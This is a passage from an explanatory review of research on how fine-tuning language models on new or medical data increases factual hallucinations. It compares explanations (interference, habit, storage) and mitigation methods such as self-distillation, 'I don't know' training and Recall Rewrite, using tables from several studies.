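These accuracies are low partly because a third of the test questions were Unknown. Accuracy on facts the model already knew well fell more than the average did. A model trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early-stopping point and 55.8% after 50 epochs.

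Gekhman and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer, after tuning, to a question that the model could answer before. This is narrower than most definitions because it excludes errors about facts the model never knew. The definition also doesn't depend on how confident the model is, but these models answered every question, so each fact they lost became a wrong answer given without warning.

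The harm also spread to seven types of question that were not in the training data. The fitted line for these questions was 36.2 + 3.2 × *K* − 3.0 × *U*, so learning the Unknown half of a mixed set would lower accuracy by 1.5 points. For example, training on where places are could make a model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for the habit explanation. The result is suggestive, but interference could also spread between question types that contain similar names.

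They also tried replacing the answers to the Unknown half with "I don't know". The table converts their results into outcomes per 100 test questions.

| Training answers for Unknown facts | Stage | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Early stop | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

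At the early-stopping point, the guess rate dropped from 100% to 35%. The model lost about 7 right answers and avoided about 35 wrong ones, so the change is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the credit for a right one. Long training also did less harm. The model declined a few more questions, but its accuracy on those it answered stayed at 61.8%.

### Invented towns

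Kaplan and colleagues repeated the basic experiment on Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. Without the Unknown facts in training, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, ended 11 to 12 points lower when the training included Unknown facts.

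To tell the explanations apart, the researchers invented towns and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the rest were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

Teaching the model a million invented facts lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points when the facts used realistic names, and by about 4 points when they used random identifiers. With smaller sets of facts, random identifiers lowered accuracy by no more than about 4 points.

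This is hard to reconcile with the storage explanation, because both sets contain the same number of facts. The facts would also fill only a small part of the model's capacity. An eight-character identifier of this kind holds 32 bits, and a choice among 200 countries takes about 8 more, so a million facts take about 40 million bits. At two bits per parameter, the model can hold about 3 billion bits.

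The habit explanation does not fit well either, since both sets train the model to name a country for places it knows nothing about. It could fit if the model learns to guess only when a name looks like those in its training data, but the damage would then depend on resemblance, which is most of the interference explanation.

The researchers also made intermediate kinds of names by replacing one or two parts of each realistic name with fragments of identifiers. Before any tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of these names were to those of real cities. A representation is the list of numbers a model computes for a name, and a similarity of 1 means two lists point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

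| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rose steadily with the similarity. The choice of answers mattered very little. With a million facts, the loss from realistic town names was 38 to 41 points whether the researchers paired the names with real countries, invented countries or random labels.

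Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory in which each subject's representation retrieves an answer. For each possible answer the memory produces a score, and the highest score wins. When training adds a fact about a new subject, it also changes the scores for an old one:

change in score = learning rate × effect on that answer × overlap between the two subjects

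Suppose that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of Greece by 4 for Bergadena. For a real city with an overlap of 0.5 with Bergadena, the score of Greece rises by 2. If Italy was ahead by 1.5 for that city, the model will now put it in Greece. With an overlap of 0.05, the score would rise by 0.2 and the answer would not change.

Small changes from many new facts accumulate. In this account, their typical combined size grows with the square root of the number of facts, so 100 times as many facts of the same kind cause about ten times the disturbance. The model should first forget old facts with a narrow lead. This matches the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where accuracy fell by about 21 points on MaybeKnown facts and 13 points on HighlyKnown facts over the same training.

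The account does not predict the size of the losses. If the measured similarities were the overlaps in the formula, a million random identifiers would disturb old facts about as much as 400,000 realistic names, because the disturbance depends on the square of the overlap. But the identifiers caused a loss of about 4 points, while just 10,000 realistic names caused a loss of 10. The similarity measure must be only a rough guide to the overlap in the formula. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that their account predicts which kinds of names do more harm.

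### Adding facts without losing others

Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways to prevent the loss. One was to train only some of the model's layers. Models of this type alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Earlier research had linked the feed-forward layers to stored facts.

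| What the researchers trained | New facts learned | Held-out known facts right |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All layers, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All layers, known facts only | none taught | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers prevented almost all the loss, but it also kept the model from learning the new facts. This would suit a developer who wants a model to answer in a clinical format, but not one who wants to teach it about new drugs. It may also work less well in bigger models. For the two with seven and eight billion parameters, the researchers report that they had to train only one component of the attention layers to get the same protection.

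The other method, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts but penalises changes in its other predictions. The researchers first train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question format. They keep a frozen copy of this version, called the teacher, and continue training the model itself, the student, on known and new facts together. The student's training minimises the sum

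total loss = task loss + *λ* × distillation loss

The task loss is the usual one, which is low when the student gives a high probability to the correct next token. The distillation loss measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the teacher's on the same text. At each token it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

sum over all possible tokens of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's. If they agree on every token, the sum is zero. If the teacher gives Italy 90% and Greece 10%, while the student gives them 60% and 40%, the sum is 0.9 × ln(1.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.25), or about 0.23. The researchers set the method's temperature to 0.5, which exaggerates the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens before the comparison.

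The two losses conflict on the new facts, which the teacher never learned. The task loss pushes the student towards the new answer, while the distillation loss pulls it back towards the teacher's output. A larger *λ* protects old facts better but slows the learning of new ones. With *λ* at 1, the student learned almost as many new facts as under ordinary tuning, and its accuracy on held-out known facts ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 under ordinary tuning.

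The penalty mattered most for the likely wrong answers. In a run with 10,000 realistic names, the researchers applied it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens, and accuracy fell by about 3 points. With 76 random tokens it fell by about 10, the same as without any penalty. Methods that restrict changes to the parameters also reduced forgetting much less than self-distillation did. One of these was LoRA, which K2's developers used for tuning. In its best setting, it left accuracy on held-out facts at 83.4%, so training a small set of added parameters does not by itself preserve a model's old knowledge.

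The researchers then tried a more realistic training set, 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. A larger model picked out the examples that contained facts and wrote short questions about them. The researchers tested Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 229 questions that it could reliably answer at the start. They also measured how often a judge model preferred Qwen's responses to reference responses.

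| Training on Alpaca | Responses preferred | Known facts right at the end | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | |
| Ordinary tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | +3.1 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | +4.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues emphasise a 7.4-point fall in accuracy on known facts under ordinary tuning, but they measure it from a peak of 86.9% after the third epoch. The model finished 2.6 points below where it started, a loss of about six questions out of 229. Stopping after the third epoch would have given it better recall than it had before tuning. A developer might easily miss that stopping point, because ordinary tuning produced its most preferred responses after the fourth epoch, when accuracy had already dropped to 80.3%.

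The Alpaca test shows a modest risk in ordinary instruction data. A specialist training set could well be riskier because it is likely to contain more facts that are new to the model, many of them about things with similar names.

### Which kinds of knowledge suffer

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied where hallucinations occur after a model is taught new facts. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, field of study and university. Through continued pretraining, they taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B the biographies of 2,000 of them, using half of these for tuning and the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown to the model.

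A baseline model was tuned only on questions about known people. The known people in the training questions were then replaced with unknown ones, for one type of fact at a time. The table gives accuracy on questions about the test people and on a separate set of real-world questions.

| Type taught with unknown people | Birth year | Death year | Field | University | Real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
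| None (baseline) | 54.9% | 65.0% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Birth year | **25.2%** | 61.8% | 51.3% | 43.0% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 52.1% | **32.2%** | 51.1% | 42.6% | 16.8% |
| Field | 53.9% | 62.7% | **24.4%** | 44.5% | 16.5% |
| University | 52.8% | 63.5% | 50.8% | **17.9%** | 14.3% |

Accuracy fell by at least half on the type of fact that the model had learned about unknown people, and by no more than about three percentage points on the other types. Those types were partly protected because the training still included known examples of them. The real-world questions had no such protection, and accuracy on them fell by two to six points, a large drop from a baseline of 20%.

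The pattern was similar with real facts, where accuracy fell by 37% on the affected type, 3% on other types and 7% on the separate real-world set. Accuracy on the affected type also fell in larger models, by 81% in Qwen3-8B and 74% in Qwen2.5-32B after a single epoch. Qwen2.5-32B has about 20 times as many parameters as the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so limited capacity is again an unlikely cause.

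The mix of known and unknown facts within each type also mattered. When Dang and colleagues replaced only some of the known examples of a type, accuracy declined slowly until unknown facts dominated. Once they removed the remaining known examples, even a small number of unknown facts did severe damage. The experiments did not test medical data, but by extrapolation, a medical training set that is familiar to the base model overall might still do harm if it included, say, a block of questions on rare enzyme disorders to which the model knew none of the answers.

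Dang and colleagues trace the damage to the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the question as it produces an answer. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model gave less weight to the person's name and became less accurate. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to its original state, the model lost much less accuracy on the affected type and on the real-world questions. This suggests that the shift in attention helps cause the errors.

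They also found that the damage spreads more through shared wording than through shared meaning. They taught the model reasoning tasks about unknown people, such as deciding whether a person's birth year is odd, and then tested variants of each task.

| Variant | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Original task | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning (for example, "even" for "odd") | 16.6% |
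| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9% |

This seems to conflict with the result for random identifiers, which did little harm even though they appeared in exactly the same question as the real cities. But all the people in this experiment had names of the same style, and many shared a surname. Both results make sense if the damage depends on similar names and similar wording makes it worse. Neither team varied both the names and the wording, so this is a guess.

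Teaching new facts through continued pretraining can cause the same problem. Dang and colleagues tested this with the same questions and answers joined into running text. With a small amount of text, learning the birth years of unknown people lowered accuracy on known people from 65.5% to 56.0%. With ten times as much text, accuracy was 13.0%, compared with 81.7% for a model trained on the same amount of text about known people. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of times training updated the parameters. Journal articles are much more varied than these questions, so the result may not apply to continued pretraining as developers normally use it.

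### Lost facts and new guesses

A model that stops giving a right answer may still have the fact stored. Dang and colleagues trained a model mostly on unknown facts and ended with known facts, which made up 20% of the training data. Accuracy on the test people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, although the added examples were about other people. Shuffling the same examples through the training data helped less. The model had no chance to relearn the test facts, so it must have kept many that it failed to retrieve without the added examples.

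Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar gap in a simpler setting. They trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their own output, but they lost the ability to interpret those rules in a given text only after far longer training. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly. None of these tests involved factual questions, but they make it more plausible that tuning often blocks access to knowledge before it destroys it.

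Interference is therefore the best-supported explanation for lost facts, and storage is the least supported. The habit explanation is harder to judge from these experiments because they mostly measure accuracy on facts the model knew before tuning. A habit of answering regardless of knowledge should show up mainly on questions the model could never answer, where it would guess instead of declining.

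Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) test this better in *Stick to What You Know*. They tuned Qwen3-4B on general instructions with long responses, and varied how many of the factual claims in those responses the base model already knew. Every version of the training set had 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 refusals. They then asked each tuned model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

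| Known claims in the training responses | Biographies declined | Claims supported | Unsupported claims (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | about 2,500 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | about 6,500 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | about 5,700 |

Each training set contained the same number of refusals, yet the model trained only on known claims declined far more often, as the habit explanation predicts. This is probably because its training data paired missing knowledge with refusal. The other two sets also included full answers that the model lacked the knowledge to give, which taught it to answer anyway. The model trained only on known claims was wrong less often but also less informative, producing about 2,700 true claims compared with 4,300 for the model trained on the half-known set.

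Becker and colleagues tested only one model and could not keep the length of the training responses constant. Responses with only known claims averaged 16.5 claims each, compared with 12.6 for responses with no known claims. Still, the difference in refusals is too large to dismiss, and it appears in long answers, which the other experiments do not cover.

Habit and interference therefore seem to cause different errors. Interference makes a model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right, which self-distillation addresses. Training on "I don't know" mainly addresses habit, which makes a model guess when it never had the answer. Developers of specialist models may need both methods, but the evidence comes from tests of general knowledge and from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest open model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and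 PaLM 2-S dates from 2023. A stronger base model would probably have learned more of the facts in a medical training set already, which should reduce both kinds of error, but these experiments do not measure by how much.

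## Experiments that vary the specialist training data

Medical training sets mix definitions, mechanisms and advice, unlike lists of invented towns. To see whether this material also raises hallucination, researchers tune copies of one base model on different selections of it and give every copy the same test. They need to test the untuned model too, because comparing only the tuned copies ranks the selections without showing whether tuning increased hallucination.

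### Selecting examples that agree with the model

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection*, collected 49,000 question-answer pairs from medical flashcards and the medical wiki WikiDoc. They then took a version of Qwen2.5-7B that already followed instructions and trained it on 5,000 pairs at a time.

Knowledge-aware Data Selection (KDS) tries to keep the training pairs that agree with the answers the model already tends to give. The model answers each question ten times, with some randomness. A smaller program, trained to detect whether one statement follows from another, then checks whether each reply implies the reference answer. The alignment score is the share of the ten replies that do.

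One question is which part of the nephron, the kidney's filtering unit, reabsorbs about 20% of the potassium. The reference answer is the thick ascending limb, but all five replies that the researchers print name another part, so the pair scores low. Another question is which nerve serves the muscle that raises the upper eyelid. The model gives the right nerve every time, so that pair scores high. The judging program was right on 89 of 100 cases that the researchers labelled by hand.

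A second score, for consistency, ignores the reference answer and measures how far the ten replies agree. The program groups replies with the same meaning, and the researchers calculate the entropy of the groups:

entropy = −(*p*₁ × ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ × ln *p*₂ + …)

Here *p*₁ is the share of replies in the first group. Ten replies with one meaning have an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. Low entropy gives a high score. The score is useful when reference answers are unreliable, but a model that makes the same mistake ten times also looks perfectly consistent.

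The researchers ranked the pairs by either score or by their sum, dropped near-duplicates and pairs that the model rated as poor, and trained on the top 5,000. They then gave Qwen the three reasoning tests from Med-HALT. The table shows its accuracy.

| Medical training data | False confidence | Fake questions | None of the above | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 74.8% | 35.2% | 51.1% |
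| 5,000 random pairs | 46.2% | 53.2% | 15.1% | 38.2% |
| 5,000 chosen by alignment | 48.2% | 56.4% | 22.0% | 42.2% |
| 5,000 chosen by consistency | 48.9% | 51.2% | 23.8% | 41.3% |

Tuning on random medical pairs lowered average accuracy by about 13 points. Selection recovered three or four of those points, so even the best selection left the model well below its accuracy before tuning.

Zhong and colleagues put more weight on Med-HALT's penalty score, which fell from 34.46 to 18.25. They report this as a drop of 16.21%, but that figure is in points, and the score nearly halved. Selection by consistency raised it to 28.11, which is 9.86 points higher than with random pairs.

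As in the original Med-HALT paper, the individual scores cannot be right. On the false-confidence test, the untuned model has an accuracy of 43.28% and a score of 54.86, although penalties can only pull the score below the accuracy. Each error carries a quarter-point penalty, so an answer that changes from right to wrong lowers the score by 1.25 points. The accuracies therefore imply a fall of 16.15 points after random tuning and a gain of at most 5 points from selection. The fall is about as large as reported, but the gain seems to be only half as large.

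The damage was also uneven. Random tuning slightly improved the false-confidence result but lowered scores on the two tests where the model has to reject either a nonsensical question or three plausible but wrong options. Flashcards always have an answer, so training on them may have taught the model to treat every question as answerable. Some of the loss could instead come from replies in the wrong format, which badly distorted the original Med-HALT results, but the researchers do not report how many replies the scoring program failed to read.

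A developer would have seen little warning in ordinary exam scores. After random tuning, Qwen's accuracy fell from 62.1% to 60.8% on MedQA and from 56.2% to 55.7% on the Indian exam questions in MedMCQA. Its accuracy did not change on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. Meanwhile, the model had learned to write like its training data, and its answers to flashcard and wiki questions not used in training overlapped much more with the reference wording than before.

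Longer answers are harder to judge. The researchers also tuned LLaMA-3-8B and used GPT-4o-mini to compare its free-text answers, and it rated those from the model trained on selected data as better. One question was about the average maximum muscle percentage of a six-foot, 210-pound man. The model trained on selected data answered 40–50% and attributed the range to standards set by NHANES, a US health survey. The researchers treat this as accurate because GPT-4o gave the same range. But GPT-4o gave it for very muscular people such as bodybuilders, and NHANES collects data and does not set standards. Training on the selected data may have made a confident but wrong answer sound more impressive.

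A more basic limit of KDS is that it does little to add new facts, because it discards the pairs that contain them. Training only the attention layers also does little to add new facts.

### Training on the questions a model gets wrong

In *KaFT* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2025), much the same team tried keeping the conflicting examples but reducing their influence. They used the 10,178 training questions of MedQA. They shuffled each question's answer options into ten different orders, collected ten replies from the model for each order, and scored the question by the share of its 100 replies that were right. They then sorted the questions into four equal groups, from those the model missed most often to those it nearly always got right.

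The first experiment trained LLaMA3-8B on only the most-missed quarter of the questions. The model then averaged 27.2% accuracy on six sets of English and Chinese medical exam questions, compared with 54.4% after training on the same number of randomly chosen questions.

Zhong and colleagues also divided the MedQA test questions into four groups by difficulty for the model. After training on the most-missed quarter, the model scored between 25% and 29% on all four groups, including the easiest, where models trained on any other quarter scored about 99%. The researchers take its higher score on the hardest group, 29% against 6–13% for the others, as a sign that it learned something. A simpler explanation is that the model seems to have stopped using what it knew and started guessing on all the questions. Guessing among four options gives 25%, which is lower than a model scores when it knows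 the answers but higher than it scores when it holds firm false beliefs.

KaFT itself trains on all the questions but multiplies the training loss by 0.1 for the most-missed quarter, 0.5 for the next quarter and 1 for the remaining half. The researchers compared this with dropping the most-missed quarter, and with keeping it but replacing its correct answers with the model's own. The table gives average exam accuracy and accuracy on HaluEval, a general test in which a model reads a text and decides whether it contains a hallucination.

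| Training on MedQA | LLaMA3-8B: exams | LLaMA3-8B: HaluEval | Mistral-7B: exams | Mistral-7B: HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 55.9% | 43.3% | 52.8% |
| All questions, equal weight | 54.6% | 55.4% | 46.6% | 56.5% |
| Most-missed quarter dropped | 55.3% | 56.6% | 48.2% | 57.0% |
| Most-missed quarter given the model's own answers | 55.6% | 56.9% | 47.3% | 57.6% |
| KaFT weights | 56.0% | 57.4% | 49.0% | 58.5% |

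Training only on the most-missed quarter of the training data lowered LLaMA3-8B's HaluEval accuracy to 46.6%. The paper reports this as a drop of "up to 9.24%", which is in percentage points. The relative drop is about 17%. Mistral-7B lost only 2.8 points.

HaluEval is weak evidence about confident errors, because spotting false statements in someone else's text is a different skill from avoiding them in your own. It is also a yes-or-no task, so guessing should get about half the answers right, and the untuned models did barely better than that. The 9-point fall comes from an extreme training set that no developer would choose. Ordinary tuning on all of MedQA lowered LLaMA3-8B's score by less than half a point and raised Mistral-7B's by almost four points.

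In the row for the model's own answers, many of the training answers are medically wrong, yet three of the four models tested did better on exams after training on them than after training on the correct answers. The harm thus seems to come more from contradicting what the model had already learned than from false statements in the data. Using this method for a medical product would be hard to defend, because it trains the model on its own mistakes.

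Models did better when the researchers put back a quarter of the most-missed questions than when they dropped all the conflicting ones. All of these results are for multiple-choice questions and models of eight billion parameters or fewer.

### Rewriting the answers

Selecting or weighting whole examples is crude, because a long answer can contain nine familiar claims and one new one. Becker and colleagues work on the separate claims. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, changes each training response before tuning so that it contains only what the base model can recall:

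1. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, splits the response into short claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
2. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions that the claim would answer.
3. The base model answers each question twice, with no documents.
4. GPT-5-mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one.
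6. GPT-5-mini rewrites the response without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it writes a refusal instead.

Suppose a response says that amoxicillin is a penicillin. The claim is kept if answers to three of the five questions support it and one contradicts it, but removed if only one answer supports it, even if none contradict it. For Qwen3-4B, about 79% of the knowledge-dependent claims were kept.

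The researchers applied this to 3,468 general prompts and responses from Open Assistant, a crowd-written collection, and compared it with three alternatives. FLAME replaces the response with the base model's answer. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's answer but removes claims that Wikipedia does not support. UNIT removes claims with a low probability under the base model. The first table covers biographies of 500 people. The figures for unsupported claims are calculated from the published percentages.

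| Training responses | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

The second covers WildHalu, a set of 500 people, places, products and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page.

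| Training responses | Subjects declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 8,059 | about 2,500 |
| FLAME | 6 | 7,882 | about 2,900 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | about 1,900 |
| UNIT | 0 | 8,111 | about 1,900 |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | about 1,200 |

FLAME does not help, probably because the base model's own answers contain hallucinations and tuning then reinforces them. This fits poorly with the KaFT result, where a model's own wrong answers did little harm. Picking an exam option and writing several paragraphs may be too different to compare.

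Recall Rewrite produced the fewest unsupported claims by far. In the biographies it produced about 2,500 fewer supported claims and 7,000 fewer unsupported ones, so it is the better choice if a false claim does more than about a third as much harm as a true one does good. On WildHalu it produced 1,900 fewer supported claims and 1,300 fewer unsupported ones, so it is the better choice only if a false claim does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a true one does good. That condition seems easy to meet for drug doses, but perhaps not for general background reading.

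UNIT seems to offer the better trade-off, because it cut unsupported claims by about a third in the biographies and a quarter on WildHalu while keeping almost all the supported ones. Becker and colleagues favour Recall Rewrite because it has the highest scores. It raised FActScore on the biographies from 34% to 76%, but their version of FActScore counts every refusal as a perfect answer. Among the biographies that the models wrote, the share of claims that were supported rose from 36% to 56%.

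To test whether models refuse the right questions, the researchers used UnknownBench, which pairs answerable questions with ones that rest on a false premise or an invented concept. Its published precision and recall figures give the share of each kind that a model refuses.

| Kind of unanswerable question | Unanswerable refused: ordinary → Recall Rewrite | Answerable refused: ordinary → Recall Rewrite |
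|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Real question with a noun replaced by an invented one | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

Needless refusals roughly doubled in all three sets, and a medical assistant that refused nearly half of the answerable questions would soon lose its users. The share of questions the model handled correctly rose by three or four percentage points in two sets and fell by two in the other. Recall Rewrite has mostly made the model more cautious, and only slightly better at telling which questions it can answer.

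General ability declined only slightly, with the average score on tests of coding, arithmetic, instruction following and common misconceptions falling from 69.8% to 68.9%. The largest drop, about three points, was in instruction following, where the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing. It did as well as before on the prompts it answered.

Later training may achieve something similar without any rewriting. Becker and colleagues also tested the public checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model. After supervised fine-tuning, 31% of the claims in its biographies were supported. Preference training raised this to 46%, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards raised it to 52%, while refusals rose from 9 to 229. Nobody has shown whether knowledge-aligned tuning would add anything on top of those stages. That method is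 expensive because it needs many model calls for every claim. Its training data was all general, and the researchers list specialised domains among the settings that still need testing.

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, go down to single tokens. They mark the words in a training response that state facts and give each sentence a risk score, which it can inherit from an earlier sentence that it relies on. On risky factual tokens they add a second loss:

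extra loss = risk × (−ln(1 − *p*))

*p* is the model's probability for the token in the training response. The bracketed term is 2.3 when *p* is 90% and 0.7 when *p* is 50%, so the penalty mostly affects overconfident predictions. The penalty applies only if that token is the model's most probable token and would remain so after the correction. The model still learns the sentence but gives it a lower probability than it would without the penalty.

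The gains over ordinary tuning were small. Average accuracy on three factual tests rose by 0.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.8 for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1-8B. For Qwen3-4B, some other penalty strengths did slightly worse than no penalty, so the 0.5-point gain may be due to chance. The models also had reference passages in these tests, so Xu and colleagues measured how well tuned models use a text, not whether they invent less without one.

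### Tuning combined with retrieval or a fact checker

Some studies report that specialist training reduces hallucination. Rakin, Shibly and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation Models for Question Answering*, adapted a retrieval system to hotel customer service and used 100 test questions. Ninety concerned passages into which they had inserted false or contradictory details, to see whether the system would rely on the passage or on what it had learned in training. The other ten had no matching passage. Annotators sorted the replies without knowing which system had produced them.

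| System | Hallucinated or irrelevant | Fully correct | Ambiguous | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 29 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Answering part and question encoder tuned | 23 | 26 | 42 | 7 |
| Document search tuned as well, separately | 20 | 22 | 43 | 9 |
| Everything tuned together | 15 | 18 | 37 | 24 |

Hallucination was almost halved in the fully tuned system, but the number of completely correct replies also fell, from 40 in the untuned system to 18. Much of the drop in hallucination apparently came from vaguer answers, in which falsehoods are harder to detect. Tuning also did not teach the system to decline to answer, and it hallucinated on all ten questions that had no matching passage.

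Rakin and colleagues found a different pattern on a separate set of ordinary hotel questions, where exact matches with the reference answer rose from 4% to 17% after tuning. Tuning may well have improved everyday answers while leaving the system poor at handling doctored documents. The system used BART, a small language model that predates ChatGPT, and a current model would probably lose less accuracy. The comparison does have a baseline, because the untuned system answered the same questions.

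In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 3.1-8B to summarise hospital records, using discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a large database of intensive-care patients. They added a checker with fixed rules that breaks a summary into statements with an item, an attribute, a value and a time, finds the closest match for each in the patient's record, and looks for conflicts. If the record gives a creatinine level of 2.1 and the summary gives 1.2, the statement fails the check.

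The paper reports that tuning reduced hallucination but gives no result for the untuned model. It does give enough data to assess the checker. The published error rates imply that about 940 of the 3,786 statements in 104 summaries were unsupported, and the checker caught 69% of these. It passed 2,628 statements, of which 288 were unsupported, so a reader who trusted only the passed statements would face an error rate of 11% instead of 25%. The checker also wrongly flagged about 500 supported statements.

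A quarter of the statements lacked support, which is a lot for a model that the researchers describe as producing minimal hallucinations. It is also hard to reconcile with the judgment of their two clinicians, who found 97 of the 104 summaries consistent with the record. Perhaps the clinicians accepted small discrepancies that were labeled as unsupported when each statement was checked separately.

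The same gap in design limits *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal and colleagues, 2026). Porwal and colleagues tuned the chat version of Llama-2 7B on 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library that the model had probably never seen. GPT-4 marked 18% of the tuned model's test answers wrong. When asked whether Lamini, which works mainly with text, could also handle audio and video, the tuned model replied that it could do so effectively. According to the reference answer, Lamini is not designed for video.

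The researchers also tested 39 function names from the library in four stages, moving on only with the names that passed.

| Task | Self-explanatory names | Obscure names |
|---|---|---|
| Names tested | 23 | 16 |
| Describe the function | 20 | 3 |
| Name the function that does a given job | 9 | 0 |
| Pick it out from similar invented names | 1 | 0 |
| Compare it with a function on another platform | 0 | 0 |

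The model seems to have learned very little and filled the gaps by guessing from function names, which is easy with a name like "add_data". But the untuned model was not given these tests, so the 18% error rate doesn't show whether tuning caused the guessing. The untuned model might have described the same 20 functions from their names alone, in which case tuning changed little. Or it might have said that it did not know them, in which case tuning replaced those refusals with guesses.

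A fair comparison of tuning with retrieval would put the same questions to four systems: the base model and the tuned model, each with and without documents. None of these studies tested all four. Becker and colleagues consider retrieval or continued pretraining better suited to adding knowledge, citing Ovadia and colleagues (2024) among others. They also cite Thulke and colleagues (2025), who made a retrieval system more faithful to its documents by removing training answers that strayed from them, so tuning and retrieval can be combined. Porwal and colleagues unintentionally came close to a comparison, because they graded the tuned model's descriptions of functions against summaries that the untuned Llama-2 wrote from the relevant documentation.

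## Released medical models compared with general ones

The tuning experiments above mostly used small models and a few thousand training examples. Released medical models have often been trained on much more data, including millions of journal articles or large collections of medical questions and answers. Researchers compare these models with general ones in two ways. Some studies test a *matched pair*, which is a medical model and the base model it was made from. If the two differ in nothing else, any difference in their scores comes from the specialist training. Other studies compare a group of medical models with leading general models. This helps a hospital choose a model, but it cannot show whether the medical training helped, because the groups also differ in age, size and design.

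### Ten medical models and their base models

One research team published the strictest matched comparison in two versions. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested seven medical language models on exam-style questions. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) tested ten and added questions about clinical notes. The ten models have 7 to 70 billion parameters and were made from Llama 2, Llama 3 or Mistral 7B. They include Meditron, three versions of Med42, and BioMistral, whose developers continued Mistral's pretraining on biomedical articles.

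The exam-style questions came in 13 sets, and eight more sets used clinical notes. The clinical-note tasks included determining whether a note supports a statement, whether the patient has diabetes, and what an abbreviation means in context.

A language model's score can depend heavily on how a question is laid out, so Jeong and colleagues chose a prompt for each model separately. They tested each model on practice questions with all 110 combinations of 11 layouts and 10 sets of three worked examples, and kept the combination that gave the highest accuracy. For tests without worked examples, they chose only the layout.

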